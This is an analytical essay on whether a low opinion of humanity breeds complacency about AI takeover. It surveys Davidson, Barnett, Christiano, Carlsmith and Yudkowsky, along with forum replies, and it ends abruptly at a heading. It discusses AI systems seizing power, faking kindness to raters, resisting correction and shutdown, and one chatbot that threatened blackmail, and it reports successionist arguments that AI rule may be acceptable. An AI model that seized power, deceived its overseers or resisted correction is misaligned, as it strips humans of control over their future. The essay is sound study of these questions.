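# Whether doubting human values breeds complacency about AI takeover

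## What is the worry, and what terms does it rest on?

Some people argue that humans are cruel, selfish or short-sighted enough that a future run by artificial intelligence might be no worse than one run by humans. Others worry that people who accept this argument may stop caring whether AI takes over, and would then be unlikely to give much time, money or political support to preventing it.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, states the worry in his essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*: "If the current state is bad, risking its loss is less dreadful." He lists this among ideas that could make the replacement of humanity feel acceptable. He discusses why such ideas might spread whether or not they are true, but does not measure anyone's resolve. So it remains open whether doubt about humanity has this effect, and whether the effect would be bad. Both questions depend on a few terms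 that writers on AI use in different senses.

### Takeover, sudden and gradual

AI takeover means AI systems gaining decisive control over the world, suddenly or gradually, against the will of most humans. In the more familiar, sudden version, highly capable systems outmanoeuvre the people and institutions that might have stopped them, perhaps after pretending to cooperate for a time.

The slow version of AI takeover requires no plot or jump in capability. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to function. For over a century, around 60% of US economic output has gone to paying for labour. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears,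 and steering gets harder too, because replaceable workers have little bargaining power. Firms that insist on human decision-makers lose out to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can use their growing wealth to lobby against attempts to slow it. The process ends with people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", possibly permanently.

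Kulveit and colleagues say they are not arguing about whether today's institutions are ethical or just. A reader with a low opinion of humanity could therefore accept every step of their account and still ask what would be lost.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" only for AI systems that actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He sets aside cases where AI makes the world too complex for humans to shape, or where a group of humans uses AI to seize power for itself. The wider sense, which covers both fast and slow routes, suits the worry about complacency better, because a person who does not mind who is in control has no more reason to resist the slow one than the fast one. This sense still excludes a human dictator with obedient AI, since a human is then in control, and handover, where humans deliberately give an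 AI they trust lasting authority over society.

The related term "loss of control" has a somewhat different meaning. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition from this year's International AI Safety Report, an expert review, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI could meet that definition without ruling anything. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) add in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that AI-caused disruption alone can leave people unable to set and reach their own goals, even if no AI gains control in their place.

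Whether an AI holds control is a separate question from whether things then go well. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, classifies outcomes by both, and includes the possibility of an extremely powerful AI that humans can no longer control but that improves human welfare. If "takeover" meant "bad outcome", the claim that AI rule would be no worse than human rule would be false by definition.

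A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers meant to give it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more broadly, to include conflict with what users, particular communities or society as a whole may intend. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened to blackmail and expose a user, which nobody had intended. An AI that seizes power would almost always be misaligned in the narrow sense, since few developers mean to build such a thing. But because misalignment is a mismatch with somebody's intentions, a misaligned AI's goals could be much worse than its developers' or, at least in principle, better.

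### Disempowerment and extinction

Bales mainly examines the step from "AI systems become powerful" to "humans become powerless", which he thinks writers on takeover have neglected. A quick argument for this step is that whatever power one party gains, another must lose. Bales replies that this argument conflates two meanings of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate it does disempower them. But one party can gain power to do things without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect them to seek power to do things. The claim that humans would be disempowered therefore needs a further argument.

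He distinguishes three things that humans might lose:

- **Domination** is AI systems holding illegitimate power over humans. Bales concentrates on cases where they actively use it.
- **Incapacitation** is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do.
- **Disenfranchisement** is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A world under one human tyrant is not disenfranchised in this sense, because a human is still deciding.

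Humans could lose nearly all influence over the larger course of events without being hungry or enslaved. In one of Bales's cases, humanity keeps control of most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment, partly because the answer depends on how bad one thinks the outcome is.

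Bales finds two routes from AI power to these losses. In the first, AI systems control humans to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This works only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to overpower people but still has something to gain or fear from them. The argument is simplest if force serves the AI better than trade. In the second, AI systems take resources that people need, whether or not those people are useful or threatening. This is most likely if the systems have broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and are never satisfied. An example is a program told to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, rather than to advise on a single share trade within the next minute. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants these assumptions about AI, but that existing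 arguments for the assumptions are speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

Bales deliberately leaves out extinction, but he notes two links between it and disenfranchisement. People who care whether humanity survives now make many decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection. Extinction would also end human influence. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, counts extinction as one form of permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep the two separate and add irreversible collapse of civilisation as a third endpoint. On their definition, humanity can be permanently disempowered while people go on living in material comfort. Kulveit and colleagues describe a range of disempowerment. At the mild end, people stay rich but their share of economic influence shrinks towards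 nothing. At the severe end, which they think could lead to extinction, people cannot afford necessities even though the economy appears to be booming.

The worry about complacency depends a good deal on which of these a person has in mind. Someone might be relaxed about humans having no say in how distant galaxies develop and still object strongly to being killed.

### Four attitudes that people run together

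Doubt about human values is a judgement about people alone. A prosecutor who spent twenty years on war-crimes cases might conclude that most people will go along with an atrocity if their neighbours do, without forming any view about how an AI would behave. She might want tighter limits on AI than her friends do, because she can picture what the men she prosecuted would have done with it.

The parity claim adds that a future controlled by AI would be, in expectation, no worse than one controlled by humans. "In expectation" means averaging over the ways each future could go, weighted by likelihood. Suppose an economist thinks human control is equally likely to produce a flourishing civilisation, which he scores at 100, or a permanent tyranny, which he scores at 0. He thinks AI control is sure to produce something middling, which he scores at 50. Both futures average 50, so he accepts the parity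 claim, even though he expects them to look very different. He might still resist a takeover, to protect his children or because he objects to anyone seizing power by force.

Indifference is having no preference about who is in control. For example, a civil servant drafting safety rules for AI companies has to choose between a strict test for power-seeking behaviour and a lax one that the companies like. She has come to think it makes no difference whether people or machines are running things in a hundred years, so she picks the lax one to avoid an argument.

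Finally, some people welcome replacement. For example, an engineer might hope that AI will succeed humanity and see safeguards that keep people in charge as obstacles to something better. Both this view and the milder view that replacement would be acceptable are called successionism.

None of these people has to adopt the next attitude. The prosecutor could not accept the parity claim without some opinion about AI. Parity would make the economist indifferent only if he believed that nothing counts except his score for the long-run future. The civil servant, who thinks it makes no difference who is in charge, has no reason to work for either side. People can also arrive at successionism without thinking badly of humans. Kulveit's essay lists other starting points, such as the idea that AI systems are our children and should inherit the world from us.

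Some people do hold some of these attitudes without the others. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards and leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. This is narrower than the parity claim because it compares AI only with one person or a small group who seized power. The note also calls AI takeover "a serious risk". In the comments on the version posted to LessWrong, a self-described long-time believer in AI risk said they had come round to the note's view but remained "highly concerned" about AI going wrong. Both statements come from people who already cared about the risk, so they show that the combination is possible but not how common it is.

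### When lower effort counts as complacency

The worry is right only if two claims hold. The first is the psychological claim that doubting human values causes people to put less effort into preventing AI takeover. Finding that doubters do less would not be enough to show this, because people who never cared much about AI risk might pick up the doubt afterwards to justify what they were already not doing. It is also not obvious in advance whether doubt would reduce effort or increase it, as the prosecutor's case suggests.

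The other claim, that the lower effort is a mistake, is normative. If only the psychological claim were true, people would be doing less about takeover and would be right to. Doubt about humanity could also be a bad reason for doing less without leading anyone to do less, in which case only the normative claim would be true.

Complacency here means putting less effort into preventing AI takeover than one's own beliefs about the stakes would justify. If AI control really were as good as human control in every respect that matters, a person who saw this and turned to other problems would not be complacent, because their indifference would be justified.

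Philosophers usually define complacency more narrowly. Kawall (2006), in *On Complacency*, distinguishes it from apathy, resignation and akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. *On Complacency* presents it as a quiet vice of drifting into easy satisfaction with one's own efforts, which allows evils to exist without causing them. Zhu, in *The Moral Obligation to Resist Complacency about One's Own Oppression*, also describes complacent people as self-satisfied. People who despair of humanity don't fit this description well, because they are dissatisfied with people in general, and some may be closer to resignation. The definition of complacency about AI takeover used here therefore leaves out self-satisfaction and includes only the gap between effort and belief.

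Because that gap depends on a person's own beliefs, someone can be mistaken without being complacent. The economist is complacent if he does nothing about takeover while believing that it could kill his children. The civil servant is harder to classify. She believes that it makes no difference who is in charge, and her effort matches that belief. If the belief is false, she is mistaken, but she is complacent only if her other beliefs, such as those about who would die in a takeover, imply that the stakes are high.

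Critics might separately accuse her of motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion because it is comforting or convenient rather than because the evidence supports it. Such a conclusion may still be true, but the person's confidence in it is not evidence that it is.

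## What is the case that humans would rule no better than AI?

Defenders of the claim that humans would rule no better than AI have different humans in mind. They might be comparing AI with a person picked at random, a person or clique that has seized power, or a plural society in which many people share control and can check one another. The choice matters a good deal because most people would rather live under a random stranger than under the leader of a coup, and would rather live in a working democracy than under either.

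Forethought's note on human and AI takeover, which Tom Davidson published in January 2025 and revised that May, makes the most detailed case. Davidson starts with the random person and then moves to the one who seizes power. His argument has four main premises:

1. People fall far short of their own moral standards, and today's AI systems come closer to meeting them.
2. This difference has a cause that may well persist. Evolution and daily life reward people for selfishness, while developers can reward AI for kindness.
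3. A human who seizes power is likely to be worse than most people, and may be cruel in ways that an AI would not be.
4. An AI able to take over would be clever enough to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make.

### What evolution and training reward

Davidson judges AI and humans by human standards, rather than crediting AI with a higher morality that humans have failed to discover. The AI models of the time struck him as humbler, kinder and less selfish than people. He offers no measurements of this, but gives a reason to expect it.

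Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and often for being cruel. Daily life still rewards some of this behavior. For example, a manager who wins a promotion by taking credit for a subordinate's work learns that selfishness works, and nobody who might have stopped him could see what he was thinking. Davidson grants that cultures have become better at punishing selfishness, but thinks people still benefit from many subtler kinds.

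Developers have more control over what an AI learns. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, some of it malicious. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate its responses, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers can encourage kindness far more often than any parent could, and can monitor the system constantly throughout. Davidson therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better, on average, than a randomly selected human.

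But raters see only behaviour, so a system that had learned to look kind would get the same ratings as a kind one. In January, Davidson wrote that this stage only ever rewards AI systems for "being" nice and helpful, and by May he had changed "being" to "appearing". He accepts that developers may increasingly reward very capable systems for tricking them, but hopes that bootstrapping might help. This would mean using AI that people already trust to check slightly more capable systems. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's note doubted that anyone would have oversight good enough to detect and punish superhuman selfishness.

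The same commenter found the story about evolution too simple. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often offer half. Fear of refusal could explain some of that generosity, so the game does not prove that people are unselfish. But humans expect fairness and will give up money to punish unfair offers, so they are not simply selfish.

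The commenter also suspected that AI agents with the same opportunities and incentives as people would behave much as people do. Incentives might also explain some of AI's good behaviour. Large restaurant chains often treat customers better than a lone proprietor does, because one bad incident can damage the whole brand, and AI companies may have similar reasons to keep their products polite. Someone replying in the thread considered this a strong point in AI's favour, since a model's misbehaviour reflects on millions of copies of it. Concern for reputation may restrain the AI products on sale today, but it would not restrain an AI that had taken over the world, because that AI would not need customers.

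### The kind of person who takes over

Davidson expects a human who seized the world to be "a pretty self-obsessed dark-triad kind of person". In psychology, the dark triad is a set of three overlapping traits: narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). People vary greatly in how moral they are, so a contest for power that favours the ruthless could select somebody far worse than average.

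Davidson offers little support for this. He mentions that humans in power have done terrible things but doesn't survey the record, and he cites no research on the personalities of people who seize power. In his January summary he described those willing to take over as "likely dark triad", but in the May version he says only that they are more likely to have such traits. The weaker wording seems about right for his evidence, though few readers will find the general idea surprising.

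He also thinks that humans are more likely than AI to do evil for its own sake. A dictator might keep enemies alive to punish them, out of revenge or because he enjoys it. An AI with strange goals might kill the same people because they were in its way, but it would gain nothing from their pain, and developers will try not to encourage sadism in training. One commenter observed that, depending on their values, a person could prefer extinction by AI to life under a human willing to inflict severe suffering.

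Davidson acknowledges one of this argument's limits. Ruthless people often mistreat others for personal gain. A ruthless person who already ruled the world and had abundant wealth would have less to gain that way, and might behave better than their rise to power would suggest.

Commenters disagreed about whether a human ruler would at least keep humanity alive. One argued that almost no competent human wants human extinction, whereas an AI that took over could easily have goals that led to it. Another replied that no human has ever held enough power to test this. This commenter argued that Hitler needed other people's cooperation even to commit genocide, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI that suited him better. The first commenter still saw a great difference between that and extinction, because survivors could one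 day build a better world. Davidson notes in passing that some humans may not object to extinction as such.

Davidson's remaining premise is about competence, which he considers very important. A ruler of the world might face unfamiliar dangers, such as a technology that would let a small group end civilisation, or a stand-off in which each side has committed itself to carrying out a threat. An AI able to seize power would presumably be clever enough to avoid the worst errors, but he admits that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. In his scenario the human has used AI to conquer the world, so good advice should be available, and the premise favours AI only over a human ruler who ignores that advice.

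### Davidson's own doubts

Forethought warns that it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions of this rough note. Davidson also thinks that having seized power counts against an AI's values as well as a human's, and that this should make people more worried about AI takeover than a comparison of averages would.

Davidson's most specific doubt is about training. The AI systems that impressed him behaved well because people had rated their responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, by moral standards he describes as liberal and Western. But developers are running out of internet text, and they may do most later training in automated environments, where an AI plays games, writes software or carries out research tasks and a program scores the result. Such training rewards whatever gets the task done. Davidson imagines an AI that acquires a drive to make progress minute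 by minute, an aversion to anything not strictly necessary for the task, or a dislike of seeing a clock that shows it is running late. If an AI with drives like these ran the world, it might use the future for something that people would find almost worthless.

He does not expect this to remove all the kindness. Developers would still do some training for good character, and he thinks the resulting systems might waste large parts of the future while still creating a lot that humans would value. Systems used in counselling and teaching could be kinder than those used in logistics or engineering. Deliberate effort could also make systems kinder. For example, a company could train a coding AI in a simulated firm instead of having it solve problems alone. The AI would deal with colleagues and customers, and people would occasionally check how it treated them.

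One commenter agreed with Davidson's view provided that developers keep training AI on text plus a little human feedback, but did not expect them to. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 already involved much more training on whether the final answer was right. Another commenter replied that this would make things harder without making Davidson's note wrong, because developers could still control an AI's values by controlling its data. The disagreement matters a great deal because Davidson's claim that AI is kinder than a random person depends on the kind of training that produced the AI systems he admired.

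### From dictators to everyone else

If all four of Davidson's premises are true, people should fear a human dictator at least as much as an AI one. But the parity claim is about human control in general, and most people who want to prevent an AI takeover want power to stay spread among many people and institutions, roughly as it is now.

Davidson's premises apply poorly to a plural society. Dark-triad traits are a particular worry in those who grab power. Some people with these traits win office in a plural society too, but courts, rivals and voters can restrain them. The comparison with a random person is also inconclusive, because institutions can behave better or worse than their members. A selfish official may act honestly because an auditor will read the accounts, while a crowd may do something that hardly any of its members would have done alone.

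Some readers still extended the question from the dictator to human control in general. The first commenter in the LessWrong thread acknowledged that their comment "slightly broadens the question". They were not confident that it would be good for, say, the US government to control the world if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area) made that possible. In their view, anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average world in which humans control AGI with the average world in which AGI is in control. The commenter did not know which was better.

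A second commenter replied that people on the site had considered the question before and, as far as the commenter could remember, had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also thought people were misreading the title of Forethought's note, which says that human takeover "might" be worse, not that it would be worse on average. The note's arguments had left the commenter thinking, with significant uncertainty, that human takeover would be better than AI takeover.

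The believer in AI risk who came to agree with Davidson made a less deliberate move. This person reported muttering "Claude for President", referring to Anthropic's AI model, when frustrated with aspects of government. But an argument that AI would be better than a narcissist who has conquered the world gives no reason to prefer it to a merely frustrating government. The commenter did not propose a takeover, however, but suggested giving an AI a fixed term as a guardian, after which people could choose a different model or end the scheme. The comment thread shows that some readers make this move, but it can't show how often.

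There is a serious argument that the clique and the plural society are less distinct than they look. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If alignment works, someone has to decide what principles the AI will follow, and the most obvious arrangement gives the final decision to the project's governing board. The board would then control how the most powerful system in the world behaves. In that case, preventing an AI takeover might leave a dozen people in charge rather than eight billion. Davidson's worries about human rulers would apply to that board with some force, although its members would not have been selected for ruthlessness in the way that people who stage a coup are.

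### Are ordinary human values a high bar?

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, makes a case against ordinary humanity rather than its worst members. He asks how bad it would be if "unaligned" AIs, meaning AIs that do not share human preferences, built the future. He first answers as a total utilitarian, for whom the best future is the one with the most total wellbeing or satisfied preferences, no matter whose they are.

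Barnett argues that humans would not be hard to match by that standard. Few people are utilitarians. Apart from having children, people seem to bring conscious creatures into existence most often to use them, for example as meat. Most would rather keep wild habitats natural than intervene to help the animals that live there. Barnett expects that if people had powerful AI that did what they wanted, they would mainly use it to make themselves and their families richer and more comfortable.

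He also doubts that real AI systems would be as alien as the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having, so their preferences will probably resemble ours without matching them. He thinks even an AI with an odd goal might not make the future worthless. He sees a person's wish for a luxury watch as no nobler than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and if both are conscious, satisfying either wish could have value. He concludes that for a total utilitarian, alignment work is plausibly about neutral and could be either good or bad.

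One commenter thought Barnett was focusing on the wrong source of value. If most of the future's value came from people who deliberately set out to create it, the selfishness of everyone else's spending would matter much less. Barnett answered that his main point was only that a utilitarian has little reason to prefer human consumption to AI consumption. This does not show that deliberate efforts to create value would be small, or that AI systems would make comparable ones. Because the future could be very large, even a small minority of altruists with a share of its resources might do a great deal of good.

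The claim that AI will pick up human values along with human ideas is also doubtful. Davidson relies on something similar when he says that the world divides naturally into concepts that humans and AI both learn. A commenter on his note objected that neural networks often end up with goals their trainers didn't want, citing a system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Another replied that this shows only that an AI may not care about what people ask it to, and that people could still recognise its goal. The distinction is fair, but it gives little support to the claim that humans would rule no better than AI, because people can recognise a goal, such as filling the universe with rulers, that would be of no value to anyone. Barnett himself accepts that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences.

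Barnett's argument and Davidson's support each other less than they seem to. Davidson's argument requires AI to turn out better than the people whose writing it learned from, while Barnett's requires it only to turn out similar. If training makes AI similar to people, AI may share the faults that Davidson finds in them.

Barnett's neutral verdict on alignment applies only to total utilitarians. He says alignment is clearly valuable to anyone who cares about the people now alive or the survival of the human species, because an AI that shared human preferences would share the very common preference for not dying. He finds the concern for people now alive compelling. He supports useful work on alignment but generally opposes pausing AI, partly because a delay would deprive people now alive of the wealth and longer lives he expects AI to bring. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that he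 would be happy to bring unaligned AI systems into the legal system and give them "some control of the future", as people do with their children. Sharing control this way would be very different from losing it in a takeover.

### When an unaligned AI might be a good successor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. His argument rests on the golden rule and doesn't require a low opinion of people. If we met aliens who had evolved as we did and were as likely as we are to be decent, we would struggle to give an impartial reason why the universe should go to us and not to them. The same would hold for an AI that came from "exactly the same distribution" of possible civilisations as ours.

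He describes a method, which he calls implausible, to show that such an AI is at least conceivable. Humans would simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produced a civilisation there, then hand control to its members if tests showed that they would do the same for others. These beings would count as AI because they ran on computers, and as unaligned because nobody had built them to do what humans want. But they would be promising successors because they had a history like ours, which a system trained by a company to do office work would lack.

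Christiano sets a demanding test, under which an AI is a "good successor" only if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth at least nine-tenths as much as an aligned AI.

He did not expect unaligned AI in general to do anything like so well. Pressed for a number, he guessed that its flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build aligned AI, and said that further thought might take the figure down to zero or above 90%. Full recovery would be parity, so his best guess fell far short of it. (His yardstick was a future with aligned AI, in which people go on working out what they want. A future under human rule of the usual quality might be worth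 less, and the gap would then be smaller.)

He was also unimpressed by the idea that people should be happy with whatever their AI "descendants" choose to do. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his reply that comparing AI to the companies we create would be just as accurate as comparing it to the children we raise. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies pursuing some analogue of profit. Barnett, who is more sympathetic to unaligned AI, says his view does not rest on the comparison with children.

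Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned one, because it would give people time to think before they did anything irreversible. He thought the question deserved study as a plausible "Plan B", in case alignment proved too hard. But the subject scared him a bit, because it seemed to give people "a license to hope for the best without any real justification".

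## Are flawed humans being compared with an idealised AI?

People who doubt that humans would rule better than AI have plenty of evidence about humans, including wars, factory farms and their own governments. Nobody has yet seen an AI run a country, so these doubters have to imagine how one would do it or extrapolate from the polite assistants that AI companies sell. Critics object that this compares real people with an idealised AI.

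An idealised AI, being wise and benevolent, would not prolong a famine to win a border dispute, but neither would a wise and benevolent human. An AI that took over would almost always have done so against its makers' intentions, which is evidence about its character.

It is easy to confuse an idealised AI with one that would seize power. In the comments on Forethought's note, the person who muttered "Claude for President" also reported asking Claude whether a more powerful version of itself would act as humanity's guardian. Claude described a ruler that would be "extremely hesitant to take direct power" except to prevent a catastrophe, and that would work to make itself unnecessary. A system that fitted this description would rarely seize power. If one of Claude's successors did seize power, the description most likely did not fit that successor.

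### What a seizure of power reveals

Conditioning on takeover means judging an AI's or a person's likely values given that they have seized power. Similarly, most house-sitters are honest, but a family that comes home to find the locks changed has learned something about its own house-sitter and can no longer infer much from the average.

Davidson does this in Forethought's note, after arguing that AI will probably be kinder than people on average. He draws two bell curves on a scale from evil to saintly. The human curve is narrow, because we know roughly what most people like, such as happiness, games, love and friendship. The AI curve is centred closer to the saintly end but much wider, because we know far less about what future AI systems will care about. A line towards the evil end marks how bad someone's values must be before they would seize power.

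His curves have no numbers on them, but some invented ones show what can happen. Suppose that goodness of values follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for humans, and mean 1 and standard deviation 3 for AI. The standard deviation measures spread. Suppose also that only those scoring below −1 seize power. The average score of those below a cutoff *c* is

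μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under that curve to the left of z. For humans, z is −1 and the fraction is 0.242/0.159, or about 1.53. For AI, z is about −0.67 and the fraction is 0.319/0.252, or about 1.27. The formula multiplies this by 3 and subtracts the result from 1.

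| | Humans | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score overall | 0 | 1 |
| Share scoring below −1 | 16% | 25% |
| Average score of those below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |

So the AIs score better than humans on average but produce worse rulers, because their scores vary more. If their standard deviation were 1, as it is for humans, the average AI that seized power would score about −1.4, slightly better than the average human who did. With the other numbers unchanged, AI rulers become worse than human ones on average once the AIs' standard deviation passes about 1.25.

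Davidson thinks contests for power favour the ruthless, so the human numbers are open to dispute too. If only humans scoring below −2.5 would seize power, and the cutoff for AI stayed at −1, the average human usurper would also score about −2.8.

Because a bell curve has no lower limit, it may also exaggerate how bad the worst AI would be. Anyone who fears a sadistic ruler more than extinction would set a minimum score for indifferent AI systems, which would raise the AI average.

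### Bad values or a failure of restraint?

Davidson then partly retracts this picture. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their willingness to cooperate and to respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. A pure consequentialist, who judges actions only by their outcomes, would want to take over whether those goals were good or bad. For example, an AI whose only goal was to end disease might conclude, perhaps correctly, that it could run the world's hospitals, laboratories and budgets better than we do.

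Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a similar point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He says the classic argument for expecting AI takeover applies about equally to an AI with perfect long-term values, because leaving control with quarrelsome and often mistaken humans would rarely be the best way to reach its goals.

On this view, a takeover mainly shows that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Davidson says this failure probably also means that the effort to give the AI good values went less well. But corrigibility could be hard to achieve for separate reasons. Some researchers suspect it is unnatural for a capable agent, since being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal. Davidson therefore treats a takeover as strong evidence against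 an AI's corrigibility and only moderate evidence against its values.

How moderate depends on how strongly restraint and goodness are correlated. We can extend the example by giving each human and each AI a separate score for restraint and letting the least restrained 16% of humans and 25% of AI systems seize power, as before. A correlation of 0 means that restraint doesn't help predict goodness, and a correlation of 1 reproduces the original example.

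| Correlation between restraint and goodness | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |

If restraint and goodness are equally correlated in humans and AIs, the AI is the better usurper only if the correlation is below about 0.44. The correlation could also be higher in humans, since a person prepared to break the law to rule everyone else probably doesn't care much about them. Even if it were perfect in humans, the AI would be the better usurper as long as its own correlation was no higher than about 0.67.

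So to prefer the AI, Davidson needs AI systems to start with better values on average, and those values to survive fairly often when corrigibility fails. Someone who fears the AI more has to think that good values and corrigibility usually fail together, or that the AI's values were never that good on average. The two could plausibly fail together because the same company trains both with much the same methods, and an AI that can fake kindness can probably fake obedience too. One commenter on Forethought's note similarly argued that the difficulty of alignment affects both the chance of a takeover and how bad the AI's values would be if one happened.

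Even a moderate update counts against AI. Davidson still leans towards preferring an AI usurper, partly because he expects human usurpers to be bad as well.

Another commenter in the thread argued that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds where developers only just failed with worlds where they only just succeeded, because their work matters most when success is close. An AI from a near miss is more likely to keep some human values than one from a hopeless failure. This makes the takeover that alignment work would prevent look less bad, though the commenter added that the work might also improve the values of AI systems that did take over. A near miss is reassuring only to the extent that nearly right values would produce a nearly good future.

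### Would good values arise by default?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something that has inherited human morality in detail shapes it. Human values have many parts, and he thinks there are several whose loss, even alone, could ruin everything.

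Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all our values except boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has helped no one. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value experience, and nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

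Yudkowsky argues that even a very intelligent mind would find endless repetition pointless only if it already disliked repetition. Human boredom is a product of our evolution. An efficient agent with other goals would explore as long as exploring helped it achieve them, and then endlessly repeat the best thing it had found.

Some readers take this to be prejudice in favour of humans. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author, replies to them in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He says he would count it as a win if the future were full of strange artificial minds having their own kind of fun. He distinguishes a selfish wish, such as his liking for vanilla ice cream, from an inclusive one, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy. He wants AI to have the inclusive wish, but he argues that it is also a human value and that an AI won't acquire it just because it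 is broad. In one of his parables, humans ask the drones of an alien ant queen whether sentient life naturally respects other sentient life, and the drones reply that this is "a you thing".

This is awkward for anyone who welcomes AI rule because they think human sympathies are too narrow. They are imagining an AI that has kept the generous part of human morality and dropped the rest, and they need to explain how it got that way. Soares acknowledges that he is stating his position more than arguing for it.

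Yudkowsky and Soares gave a more recent version in *Losing the Future*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version is much less confident than the 2009 essay. They guess that efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness, much as the chess computer Deep Blue played well without pleasure or pain. If pushed for a number, they would give "significantly less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence ends up caring about consciousness, and a lower chance that it cares about happy consciousness. They also say they wouldn't be shocked to be wrong.

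Their emphasis has also shifted to the claim that training will leave AI with values far from ours. Carlsmith quotes a recent comment in which Yudkowsky explains that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility argument, because he doubts that current methods would get AI values close enough to ours for a near miss.

### What human data changes

The obvious answer is that developers do not pick AI minds at random from everything possible, but train them first on human writing. Carlsmith contrasts this with evolution, which could not have made humans want to spread their genes as such, because until recently no human had that concept. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers try to shape their behaviour, so those concepts are available for their motives to form around. He also objects to counting every case of bad AI behaviour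 as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring the many cases of good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. (The evidence from experiments on models is a subject of its own.)

This is a good reason to doubt the bleakest version of the fragility argument, but it falls well short of putting AIs on a par with humans. An AI can understand honesty without being honest, and Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of current systems are strange underneath. His optimism rests instead on the idea that an AI needs only roughly the right motives to refuse to seize power. He compares this to recognising cats in photographs, where a system with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still get nearly every picture right. The oddity would show much more if the system had to produce the most cat-like image possible. But an AI that has taken over did not refuse, so this argument gives little reassurance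 about how it would rule.

In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that even a trace of kindness could matter. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even those that can do nothing for them, and he saw no good reason to be confident that AI would lack this entirely. An AI with a tiny amount of it might spare humanity and leave it a trillionth of the universe's resources. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and thought people should try hard to avoid one. Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of human spite, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. Training on human data makes recognisable motives more likely, including horrible ones.

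### Idealised humans and a worst-case AI

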